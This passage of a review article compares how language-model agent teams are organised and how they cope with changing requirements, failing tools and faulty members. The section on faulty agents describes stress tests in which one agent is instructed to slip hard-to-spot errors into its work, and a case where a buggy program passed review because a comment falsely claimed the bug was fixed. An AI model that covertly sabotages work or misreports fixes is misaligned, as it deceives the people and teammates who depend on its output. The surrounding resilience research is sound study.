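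When the token budget is fixed, this extra coordination leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 turns per trial and single agents 7.2, so teams had about 170 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for single agents. Equal budgets are the right way to isolate the effect of how the agents are organised, but they understate what a team can do for a customer willing to pay several times as much.

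Teams led by an orchestrator and teams of peers that discuss the work can both change course during a task, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of who decides. Who decides seems to matter much less than the task. Peers did better than an orchestrator on PlanCraft, Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus, and slightly worse on Finance-Agent and SWE-bench Verified, but success rates differed by at most about five percentage points on each benchmark. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

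In orchestrated teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus, strong subagents helped more than a strong orchestrator. Anthropic's system instead uses its stronger model as the lead agent.

### What "17.2 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 with peers, 5.1 with the hybrid and 4.4 with an orchestrator. They attribute this pattern to checking, since an orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake before it enters the answer, while the program that joins the independent agents' answers passes every mistake on. That program also doesn't use voting, so the independent agents lack a simple form of error correction as well as communication.

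The factors are the researchers' estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks fail. A single agent already fails about half the tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as many. The researchers also report the ratio of failure rates, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google blog post by two of the researchers, describes the larger figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes them easy to misread. In the paper's regression, error amplification did not significantly predict success once the other measurements were included.

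The logs show which errors an orchestrator prevents. Single agents overlooked something already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% with peers and 12.4% with the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules.

### Choosing an arrangement in advance

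Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from the language model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the regression had an *R*² of 0.373, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Yet it correctly identified the best of the five arrangements for 87% of these configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice.

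Both can be true because predictions can be far off and still rank the arrangements correctly. Suppose the real success rates are 70% with an orchestrator, 60% with one agent and 50% with independent agents, and the regression predicts 50%, 40% and 30%. Every prediction is 20 points too low, but a designer who follows them will still choose the orchestrator. Such errors lower *R*² but not the 87%, which measures only how often the top choice was right.

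The 87% applies to new configurations on the same six benchmarks. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the regression predicted its success rates poorly, so a designer with an unfamiliar kind of task cannot count on 87% accuracy. The January post reports an *R*² of 0.513 for an earlier version with four benchmarks and 180 configurations. The lower figure for six benchmarks is consistent with the pattern varying by kind of task. The coordination measurements also add little to the fit, since a regression on capability, tools and the number of agents alone reaches 0.360.

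The researchers also derive a rule from the regression: extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, and it matched the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. However, the result that passes their strictest statistical check is the unsurprising one that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The evidence that extra agents help less on such tasks is only suggestive after the same checks. The rule is a reasonable first guess, but orchestrated teams on Terminal-Bench lost a fifth of their score even though the single agents solved well under 45% of the tasks.

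### A fixed order with free roles

The agents in these studies either received their tasks or negotiated over them. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested an arrangement in between, in which agents take turns in a fixed order. Each agent reads everything the earlier ones have produced, then chooses its own role or decides to contribute nothing. She compared this sequential arrangement with three others, using eight agents that ran GPT-4.1-mini.

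| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Quality | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each chooses after reading the finished work | 0.724 | 0.829 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns all roles, then the rest work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.774 |
| Broadcast | All announce what they intend to do, then choose | 0.510 | 0.580 |
| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only the roles from past tasks | 0.503 | 0.589 |

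The sequential teams scored 44% higher than the fully autonomous "shared" ones. Their often-quoted 14% advantage over teams with a coordinator comes from a different experiment, in which 16 agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the sequential setup scored 0.875 against the coordinator's 0.767. These scores exclude the hardest kind of task, which the averages in the table include. With two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the advantage was about 12%.

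These percentages depend on the scale. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, so the lowest possible quality is 0.25 rather than 0. Measured from 0.25, the advantages are 87% and 21%. The arrangements still rank in the same order, but "44% better" has no practical meaning on such a scale.

"Centralised" here means that a coordinator plans once and cannot correct a poor division of roles after seeing the first results. The coordinator's disadvantage may therefore come from deciding early as much as from deciding for everyone. The sequential arrangement is slower. If each agent takes a minute, 16 agents in sequence take 16 minutes, while a coordinator followed by parallel work takes two.

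Dochkina concludes that weaker models do better with fixed roles. In another experiment with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, whereas GLM-5 scored 0.519 when organising freely and 0.574 with fixed roles. The idea is plausible, because an agent needs some judgement to recognise which role is missing. But the evidence for a capability threshold is weak, because both GLM-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, the small model in the first experiment, benefited from choosing their own roles in the sequential arrangement. The GLM-5 result therefore suggests that weaker models need more structure, though a fixed order may be enough.

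To test how teams cope with disruption, Dochkina removed random agents or the best-connected agent from groups of 32, or replaced a quarter of the agents with a different model. Quality recovered within one iteration each time. The agents in these tests had fixed roles (resilience score 0.844), a fixed network of contacts (0.919) or tasks assigned by skill (0.959), so the tests don't show whether self-chosen roles help a team recover. The paper gives no formula for the resilience scores, in these tests or in the table above, so it is hard to know what a difference of 0.05 means. Permanently removing an agent tests robustness rather than resilience.

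Dochkina, the study's only author, planned to release the data and code once the paper was accepted for publication. All the tasks were artificial, and no humans checked the scores. She acknowledges that language models acting as judges may prefer longer answers. That could benefit an arrangement in which every agent builds on all the earlier text.

### A task graph that the team revises

Many agents can also change a single central plan. In LATTE, a system that Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, a lead agent and four workers maintain a shared graph of subtasks. This graph resembles the dependency graph for warehouse robots, except that the agents can add to it as they learn more about the job.

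1. The lead reads the job and draws the first graph of subtasks and their dependencies.
2. In every round, a program finds the subtasks that nobody has started and that have no unfinished predecessors. Workers can do all of these in parallel.
3. The lead assigns these subtasks to workers, or idle workers claim them. If two workers claim the same one, the program decides between them.
4. Each worker sees only its own subtask and the ones directly before it. It marks the subtask as complete when it finishes, and adds any new subtasks that it has discovered.
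5. If a worker is stuck for more than four rounds, the program alerts the lead, which can release the subtask for another worker. The lead can also order a check of a doubtful result.

The researchers compared LATTE with four other five-agent teams, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The three tasks were looking for properties hidden in a dataset, repairing a faulty program and extending a library of text-processing functions. Each team did each task ten times with each model, for a total of 300 runs.

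| | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Equal agents | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Same kind of graph, fixed after planning | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT, with fixed job roles | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

The token and time figures cover successful runs only. LATTE's advantages over equal agents in accuracy and time are small enough to be due to chance, but it uses far fewer tokens, and that difference is statistically clear. Much of the reduction probably comes from agents interfering with each other less. LATTE's agents overwrote a teammate's work 4.3 times per run, compared with 22.8 under a leader and 35.4 among equal agents.

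LATTE's graph also reduced delays from stragglers. Leads took a subtask back from a stuck worker in 36% of runs. The slowest 5% of subtasks took at least 130 seconds with LATTE and 294 with the fixed graph.

The study shows that a revisable graph makes a team more efficient, but it doesn't show that these jobs needed a team, because it has no single-agent comparison. Mieczkowski and colleagues concede that building the graph may use more resources than it saves on short or simple jobs.

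### A queue without a lead agent

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes the lead agent as well. Agents in its system, DeLM, coordinate through a queue of tasks and a shared record of results.

1. The first agent reserves one part of the job for itself and puts the other parts in the queue.
2. Any agent can claim an open task or add a new one. The first claim wins, and an agent can hold only one unfinished task.
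3. As soon as an agent has a usable result, it posts a short entry in the record, with files attached if needed. It also posts approaches that failed.
4. The others read the new entries and copy useful files into their own workspaces.
5. An agent that finds a defect in a shared result posts a warning without changing the original. A corrected version follows as a new entry.
6. Each agent puts together and submits its own complete solution.

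The queue shows which task each agent is working on and whether that agent is still running. If an agent stops before finishing a task, another agent that needs the result can produce it from whatever the first agent shared.

Mao and colleagues ran DeLM on top of Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared it with the same tools used normally. In both tools, a main agent can delegate to subagents, which is what the study means by "centralised". The table gives the results on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeLM's accuracy is averaged over all its agents' submissions, so having several attempts does not in itself raise the score.

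| | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72%, 27 minutes, $9 | 82%, 131 minutes, $20 |
| Main agent with subagents | 72%, 20 minutes, $26 | 80%, 139 minutes, $31 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85%, 17 minutes, $14 | 93%, 65 minutes, $18 |
| DeLM, four agents | 82%, 13 minutes, $24 | 89%, 53 minutes, $30 |

The subagents often repeated parts of each other's work, and the main agent added rounds of testing and review. In one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for subagents. Waiting did more harm on ten long tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, where subagents lowered Claude Code's accuracy from 72% to 50%. The main agent often waited for its subagents to finish before submitting the final version, and the run ended before it submitted anything. Two DeLM agents reached 88% on the same tasks.

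Doubling the team to four agents made it faster but lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons on these two benchmarks. Each agent in a larger team builds less of its own solution and copies more, so one faulty component can end up in several submissions. Larger teams did better when the aim was to do as much as possible in two hours. On two jobs to rebuild an entire program, one agent passed 34% and 30% of the tests, two agents passed 41% and 38%, and four agents passed 53% and 50%.

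The accuracy figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only ten tasks, each run three times. The figures for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench varied by more than ten points between runs. The researchers also selected tasks that took a single Codex agent a long time, which may exaggerate DeLM's speed advantage over Codex. This selection does not exaggerate DeLM's larger advantage over Claude Code.

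### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once the arrangements are compared by what they allow the agents to do.

| Study | What "centralised" means | Can the centre change assignments during the job? | Result for agents that choose their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mieczkowski and colleagues, on distributed systems | Researchers assign every subtask | No | Worse |
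| Kim and colleagues | An orchestrator gives orders in rounds | Yes | About the same |
| Dochkina | A coordinator assigns roles once | No | Better in sequence, worse all at once |
| Mao and colleagues | A main agent delegates to subagents | Yes | Better |

Kim and colleagues' "decentralised" agents are a partial exception, since they debate an answer together rather than claim separate tasks.

Dependencies between subtasks account for some of the differences. They limit any team's speedup, but are a particular problem for a fixed plan when nobody knows them in advance. In the LATTE experiments, one of the rival teams had a graph it could not revise. In the library job, where every function was known from the start, the fixed and revisable graphs both reached 40% accuracy. In the debugging job, where one repair can reveal the next fault, the revisable graph reached 100% and the fixed one 44%.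 In the first study in the table, the preassigned teams were told every dependency, so fixed assignments were tested under the conditions that suit them best.

It also matters whether agents can see what the others have done. Agents that all choose at once may pick the same role. This is miscoordination, as with the two robots and the two doors, except that here the agents lose by making the same choice. Dochkina's agents gained a lot from reading finished work but very little from announcing intentions. Mao and colleagues removed one feature of DeLM at a time on Terminal-Bench to test directly whether seeing others' work matters.

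| Speed of two agents relative to one | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents share results only after finishing a task | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents cannot see what others are working on | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Direct messages replace the shared record | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Removing any one of these features made two agents about as fast as one, or slower. The slowest version, in which agents could not see each other's claims, came close to the 0.88 of the self-assigning teams in the first study. Accuracy fell by at most about three points, so these teams were still at least eight points more accurate than a single agent. Visibility therefore explains DeLM's speed much better than its accuracy.

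Agents that can see each other's work can still change the same thing at the same time. Cursor's file locks prevented this but left most agents waiting. DeLM gives each agent its own workspace, so agents reconcile their versions only when they copy a file. *CoAct*, a design for teams without a leader, lets agents search and calculate freely but makes them decide together on any action that changes a shared environment. CoAct did better than single agents and teams with unstructured discussion in four kinds of task, though adding agents or using a stronger model did not always help.

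Model strength may explain part of the difference, since DeLM's best results come from much newer models than those in the first study, but it can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3 Flash appears in both. In the first study, Gemini 3 Flash teams were slower when agents claimed their own subtasks than when the subtasks were preassigned. With DeLM's queue and shared record, two Gemini 3 Flash agents repaired software about 1.3 times as fast as a single agent with a simple coding tool, and raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 64%. The jobs were different, so the comparison is not exact, but a fairly weak model could evidently choose its own work when it had a reliable way to see what was already taken.

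## What happens to language-model teams when conditions change

Most of the teams in those comparisons had the same requirements, tools and members from start to finish. In ordinary use, a customer may change an order halfway through, a search service may stop responding, or one agent may start making plausible mistakes. How well a team copes depends partly on how much of its way of working was fixed before the change.

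### Fixed, generated and revised workflows

A workflow is a set of steps, such as calls to a language model, searches and tests, with rules for passing results from one step to the next. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) sort 77 papers and other resources by when a workflow's structure becomes final. Structure means which agents or other components take part, how they depend on each other and how information flows between them.

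| Workflow | When its structure becomes final | Invented example: answering customers' emails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Before the system goes into use | Every email goes to a sorter, then a writer, then a checker |
| Generated, then frozen | After a job arrives but before work on it starts | An orchestrator reads the email and sets up a team for it |
| Revised during execution | When the job ends | The orchestrator adds a refund specialist after the customer writes again |

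Yue and colleagues call a workflow dynamic if a system generates it separately for each job, even if it can't change once work begins. If a customer changes the order halfway through, a workflow fixed in this way is no more adaptable than one an engineer wrote in advance.

A workflow fixed in advance can still respond to changing conditions. Its steps are mostly language models, whose answers depend on what they read, and it may contain branches such as "if the search fails, try once more". The division of work and the order of the steps stay the same. Some systems choose which parts of a large fixed workflow to switch on for each job. This saves money on easy jobs, but these systems can't add a checker that the designer didn't include.

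According to Yue and colleagues, a fixed workflow is often enough when the jobs are repetitive, the possible steps are limited and the designer can reliably tell a good workflow from a bad one. The workflow needs to be revised when doing part of the job reveals something nobody could have known at the start. They present these conclusions as patterns across many papers, and note that very few papers measure the extra resources needed to recover after conditions change.

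### Where fixed workflows do better

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, tested fixed workflows on 19 kinds of task. Over about six weeks, each researcher wrote and tuned workflows for one to three benchmarks, and the team then tested them on examples held back from the tuning. They compared the workflows with a single ReAct agent, which had the same tools but chose its own steps by repeatedly reasoning about what to do next, using a tool and reading the result. Both used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1.

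| Task | Accuracy: fixed workflow | Accuracy: agent | Cost of 100 examples: fixed workflow | Cost of 100 examples: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances | 0.75 | 0.32 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Patient records | 0.87 | 0.69 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Planning meetings | 0.37 | 0.23 | $0.57 | $0.91 |
| Planning trips | 0.21 | 0.16 | $0.37 | $1.19 |
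| Airline rules | 0.98 | 0.89 | $0.97 | $2.40 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Maths problems with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | $0.07 | $0.69 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The fixed workflow was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks and cheaper on all of them. On average, a correct answer cost about 1.1 cents with the fixed workflow and 3 cents with the agent. A single model call without tools was cheaper still, at 0.44 cents per example, but its accuracy was only 0.47.

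The agent had to work out a procedure for every example, and its tool calls often failed because it wrote them incorrectly. The fixed workflow already contained a procedure that a person had found and tested. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left that procedure out of the agent's instructions, so the comparison measures the benefit of knowing a good procedure as well as the benefit of keeping it fixed. Better instructions might have closed part of the gap. When the researchers hand-tuned the prompts for single calls, average accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.56, largely because some of the new prompts described a procedure.

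The costs also leave out the researchers' time. If an engineer spends $2,000 worth of time on a workflow that saves about one cent per job, the savings would cover that time after roughly 208,000 jobs. If each additional correct answer is worth a dollar, the workflow would pay for itself after about 22,000 jobs. Fixing a workflow by hand therefore makes the most sense for jobs that a company does very often.

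Kumar and colleagues also had language models write and improve workflows automatically. On three of eight tasks, the resulting programs stopped using a language model. They extracted the facts from each problem by matching patterns in the text, then searched for a solution. One such program planned every meeting correctly at no running cost, whereas the hand-built workflow planned 37% correctly. Most of these programs also worked on new examples, but they depend on problems being worded in the expected way. They are the clearest example of what a designer can gain from stable conditions, but they would probably also be the first to break if conditions changed.

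### When the requirements change

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, compared single agents with several kinds of team on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Jobs in this study | What can change during a job |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 research questions that need web searches, documents or calculations | Nothing by design, though live websites and tools can change or fail |
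| GAIA2 | 128 jobs in simulated email, calendar, shopping and other applications | Messages and events arrive, requirements change and deadlines pass |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 repairs to real software | Only what the agents themselves edit |

GAIA2 has 32 jobs in each of four categories: carrying out instructions, searching, adapting to changes and acting at the right time. In one job, the agent must book a wine bar for a client and email him a confirmation. If the client replies within three minutes, the agent must also book a cab and message a group of colleagues. Otherwise it should do nothing more. The agent therefore can't know all its tasks until after it has sent the email.

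The table gives success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash doing the work.

| System | When it can change its arrangement | GAIA | SWE-bench | GAIA2 | GAIA2, adapting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A single agent chooses every step as it goes | 72.7% | 71% | 44.5% | 37.5% |
| Skill-MAS | Never, once it has set up a team | 61.8% | 76% | 24.2% | 0% |
| AutoAgents, frozen | Never, once it has set up a team | 67.9% | 69% | 18.8% | 0% |
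| MAS² | After certain events, such as a program error | 61.8% | 78% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| AOrchestra | When a subagent finishes | 75.2% | 71% | 43.0% | 24.1% |
| POrchestra | At any point when a subagent asks | 77.6% | 79% | 55.5% | 46.9% |

The frozen teams did reasonably well on software repairs, where Skill-MAS beat the single agent, but they solved none of the jobs whose requirements changed. AutoAgents also scored 0% on those jobs with the study's other two models. The original AutoAgents can revise its plan during a job, but Feng and colleagues switched this off to test a frozen plan, so the 0% applies only to the frozen version.

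These teams all have an orchestrator, so the comparison is mostly about when the orchestrator can change its decisions. It does not show that single agents generally adapt better than teams. The ReAct agent can change course after every step, unlike the frozen teams. MAS² also shows why revising a plan only after an error isn't enough. A customer can change an order without crashing any program, so the change doesn't trigger a revision.

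POrchestra, the system that Feng and colleagues designed, works as follows.

1. The orchestrator gives a subagent a goal, background information, a set of tools and a limit on the number of steps.
2. The subagent starts work. If it meets a problem it can't solve, it pauses and sends a message with its progress, the change it wants and the evidence for it.
3. The orchestrator can change the goal, information, tools or step limit. It can also stop the subagent or start another.
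4. After a change, the same subagent carries on and remembers everything it has done so far.

An agent that runs into a problem decides when to ask the orchestrator, which then decides what to change. Anthropic's 2025 research system had no such exchange between its agents and orchestrator.

A simple calculation shows how much time this can save. Suppose a subagent's assignment takes *H* steps, a problem arises at a random point, and the orchestrator can act only when the assignment ends. The average wait is then *H*/2 steps. If help is useful only within δ steps, the chance that it comes in time is

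$$P(\text{help in time})=\frac{\delta}{H}\qquad(\delta\le H)$$

When an assignment lasts 30 steps and help must arrive within three, the average wait is 15 steps and help arrives in time in only 10% of cases. Shorter assignments reduce the wait, but each new subagent starts without its predecessor's working memory.

However, subagents don't always ask for help promptly. In one GAIA task, a subagent had to find Greenland's estimated population as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. It made 26 searches and page visits before it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator then let it run code and explained how to query Wikipedia's history, and the subagent found the answer with its next action.

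When Feng and colleagues prevented the orchestrator from changing goals, success on GAIA2 fell by 10.2 percentage points, the largest fall from disabling any one kind of revision. Preventing changes to the background information, tools or step limit instead lowered success by 6.3 to 7.8 points. POrchestra also cost 36% less per GAIA2 job than the single agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each subagent processes only the information its part requires, whereas the single agent keeps processing the descriptions of 101 tools and all the earlier results throughout the job.

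POrchestra's lead over the single agent, ReAct, is less certain than the failure of the frozen teams. POrchestra completed 71 of the 128 jobs and ReAct completed 57, a difference that could be partly luck. Every team used Gemini 3 Flash as its orchestrator, so a team whose subagents ran DeepSeek had help from a second model that the single agent lacked. But POrchestra also led by 53.9% to 46.9% when Gemini 3 Flash was the only model used, and it had the highest average on GAIA2 with all three models. The same researchers designed and tested the system, so an independent test would be useful.

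### When tools fail

Feng and colleagues also took tools away from subagents at random while they worked. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. The researchers compared these subagents with an orchestrator that checked on its subagents every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks led to more recoveries but cost more. On GAIA2, more frequent checks helped when requirements changed, but could lower overall success by interrupting agents that were doing well. As with delayed warehouse robots, a new plan helps only if it can remove the problem.

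A missing tool is much easier to detect than one that still works but returns false information. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes both kinds of failure and has 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools. Agents attempt each task once without failures and once with each of four kinds of failure. The failure always affects a tool that the agent needs, so the agent can't avoid it by happening to take another route.

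| Failure | Example | Correct response | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | The first call returns an error message | Try again | 81% |
| Visible, permanent | Every call returns an error message | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Hidden, temporary | The first call returns a false value | Notice it and try again | 28% |
| Hidden, permanent | Every call returns a false value | Notice it and use another tool, or stop | 18% |

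A false value might be a negative stock count. The rates are averages over nine models whose instructions warned them about failures and explained how to recover. The models did worse without the warning. When every tool worked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The next table gives their completion rates when a tool failed.

| Tasks completed | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
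|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

When warned that tools might fail, Claude did almost as well on tasks with temporary errors as on tasks with no failures. Part of the problem is therefore that agents don't expect tools to fail, which a designer can correct with a few sentences. Even with the warning, though, both models failed more than half of the tasks in which a tool returned false values, where the agent still had to work out which results were wrong.

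The models recovered best on tasks where one tool could directly replace another, and less well on tasks with no alternative. They did worst when a replacement required a different sequence of several tools, because they had to plan more steps and often wasted calls along the way.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that recovery improves more slowly than ordinary performance as models grow. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in tasks completed without failures, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training, so this is weak evidence that larger models will remain poor at recovery.

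ToolMaze tests single agents, but its results suggest a weakness in teams that rely on requests for help. A subagent that believes a false stock count has no reason to pause and contact its orchestrator. The 92% recovery rate in Feng and colleagues' test is therefore little evidence of how well teams handle hidden failures, since catching those requires someone to check results that look fine.

### When one agent makes mistakes

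An agent that passes on plausible but wrong work creates the same difficulty for its teammates. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested the effect of such agents in six existing systems, covering three team structures. In linear teams, each agent passes its work to the next. In flat teams, all the agents discuss the work. In hierarchical teams, one agent judges or directs the work of others, who also talk among themselves.

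The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, using two methods. The first rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but added errors that others would find hard to spot. The second left the agent unchanged and altered its messages before they reached its teammates. A language model replaced a set share of the lines with faulty ones, normally 20% in every message. The other agents didn't know that one of them was faulty.

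The teams wrote short programs, solved maths problems with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two answers was better. Averaged over these tasks, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams. Because the faulty agent stayed throughout, these drops measure robustness, though Huang and colleagues call it resilience. Their conclusion puts the drop for hierarchical teams at 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, and gives no reason for the discrepancy with the 5.5% figure. If the
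 higher figures are right, hierarchical teams may be no better than flat ones, though they still do much better than linear ones.

Performance fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% on translation. A single wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a badly chosen word in a translation spoils only part of a sentence. Errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, did more harm than syntax errors, which agents often noticed and corrected. In one case, a faulty program passed inspection because it included a comment that the bug had been fixed.

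Obvious errors sometimes improved the results. In one conversation, an agent noticed an inserted error and asked the other agent to correct it. The other agent fixed it, along with an older mistake that neither had noticed. Some teams did better when more of a message was wrong, because the other agents were more likely to look at it closely.

These tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the percentages don't show how much a current team would lose. Newer models may not cope better. Faulty instructions lowered performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o, because the stronger model was better at following the instruction to hide its errors. In ToolMaze, models from 2026 rarely noticed false tool results without a warning, and a false message from a teammate looks much like a false tool result to the agent that receives it. Removing an agent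 altogether, as Dochkina did, is an easier test in this respect because the other agents can see that its work is missing.

### A leader or a second answer

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, but they attribute the result to duplicated work. Several agents work on the same problem, so the agent at the top usually sees several versions of the answer. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a third judges. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing the program, so the next agent had no other version to compare it with.

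In a hypothetical example that separates the two effects, three agents answer a question independently. The two healthy agents are each right 90% of the time, and the faulty one is always wrong.

| How the team chooses its answer | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| It uses the faulty agent's answer | 0% |
| A leader picks one of the three at random | 60% |
| The agents vote, and at least two must agree on the correct answer | 81% |
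| A leader always recognises a correct answer | 99% |

Agents can vote fairly well without a leader. A leader improves on the vote only if it is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a leader that judges poorly does worse than the vote. A leader that received only the faulty agent's answer would have to solve the problem again, whatever its place in the hierarchy. The example assumes that healthy agents make independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they all run the same model.

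Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the weaker teams, and their results suggest that checking matters more than rank. They told every agent that it could challenge the others' work, added an inspector that read and corrected all messages, or did both. The table gives the share of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear team with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| | No added checks | Agents may challenge | Inspector | Both |
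|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder has faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted in coder's messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Together, the two checks recovered 96% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from inserted errors. The team remained linear, with no agent in charge. Telling agents that they could object was enough on its own to recover more than 80% of the loss in both cases, so they were already able to find many of the errors but did not look for them without that instruction.

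This is good evidence that a team can withstand one bad worker without a hierarchy, though it comes from one team and one kind of task. A better-controlled experiment would give every team the same number of independent answers and vary only whether a leader chose between them or the team voted.

The main results also cover only faulty workers, but in a smaller programming test, Huang and colleagues corrupted agents that give instructions. MetaGPT, a linear team, solved 26.8% of the problems with a faulty coder and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. Camel, a flat team of two, solved 29.3% when the agent doing the work was faulty and 25.3% when the agent directing it was. The differences are small, but they suggest that a hierarchy protects better against workers' mistakes than against leaders' mistakes.

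### How often conditions must change before adapting pays

Fixed workflows did better than adaptive systems in Kumar and colleagues' tests but worse on GAIA2. A designer who expects only some jobs to change can use both results to estimate how to balance the two approaches.

Let *q* be the share of jobs whose requirements change. On unchanged jobs, the fixed workflow succeeds with probability *F* and the adaptive agent with probability *G*. On changed jobs, the probabilities are *F*′ and *G*′. A success is worth *v* dollars, and the agent costs Δ*c* dollars more per job. The two are equally good when

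$$q=\frac{(F-G)+\Delta c/v}{(F-G)+(G'-F')}$$

The numerator is the fixed workflow's advantage on an unchanged job, in accuracy and cost. Adapting becomes worthwhile sooner when the agent's advantage on changed jobs, *G*′ − *F*′, is larger.

Kumar and colleagues' averages give *F* = 0.64, *G* = 0.56 and Δ*c* = $0.0096. For changed jobs, the GAIA2 adaptation results give *F*′ = 0 for a frozen team. A ReAct agent, the kind Kumar and colleagues tested, had *G*′ = 0.219 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.375 with the newer V4-Flash.

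| Value of a success | Adapting pays above this share of changed jobs, with V3.2 | With V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 91% | 60% |
| $0.10 | 59% | 39% |
| $1 | 30% | 20% |
| $10 or more | 27% | 18% |

The fixed workflow is better for low-value jobs, such as sorting emails, unless most jobs change, because the extra cent matters. For valuable jobs, only accuracy matters, and the agent is better once roughly a fifth to a quarter of jobs change. If a failure also does harm, such as sending a wrong order, *v* should include the cost of that harm.

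These figures are rough because the two studies used different tasks and models. Changed jobs on GAIA2 may also be harder for other reasons, so the agent's success rate on them may understate how well it copes with change. The calculation assumes that changed and unchanged jobs cost the same, and it leaves out the cost of building the workflow.

The most doubtful assumption is that a hand-built workflow would fail on every changed job, as the frozen teams did. An orchestrator designed those teams for one job and could not test them on similar ones, which probably also explains why POrchestra beat them even on software repairs, where nothing changed. An engineer who knows that customers often change their orders can write a branch for it. If such branches raised the fixed workflow's success on changed jobs to 10%, the limit for valuable jobs would rise from 27% to 40% with V3.2, and from 18%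 to 23% with V4-Flash.

Longer jobs are more likely to change before they finish. If changes come at random and one is enough to count a job as changed, a 27% chance of change corresponds to one change every 3.2 job lengths. That is one change every 32 minutes for a ten-minute job and one every 16 hours for a five-hour job. The same office could therefore do better with a fixed workflow for short jobs and an adaptive agent for long ones.

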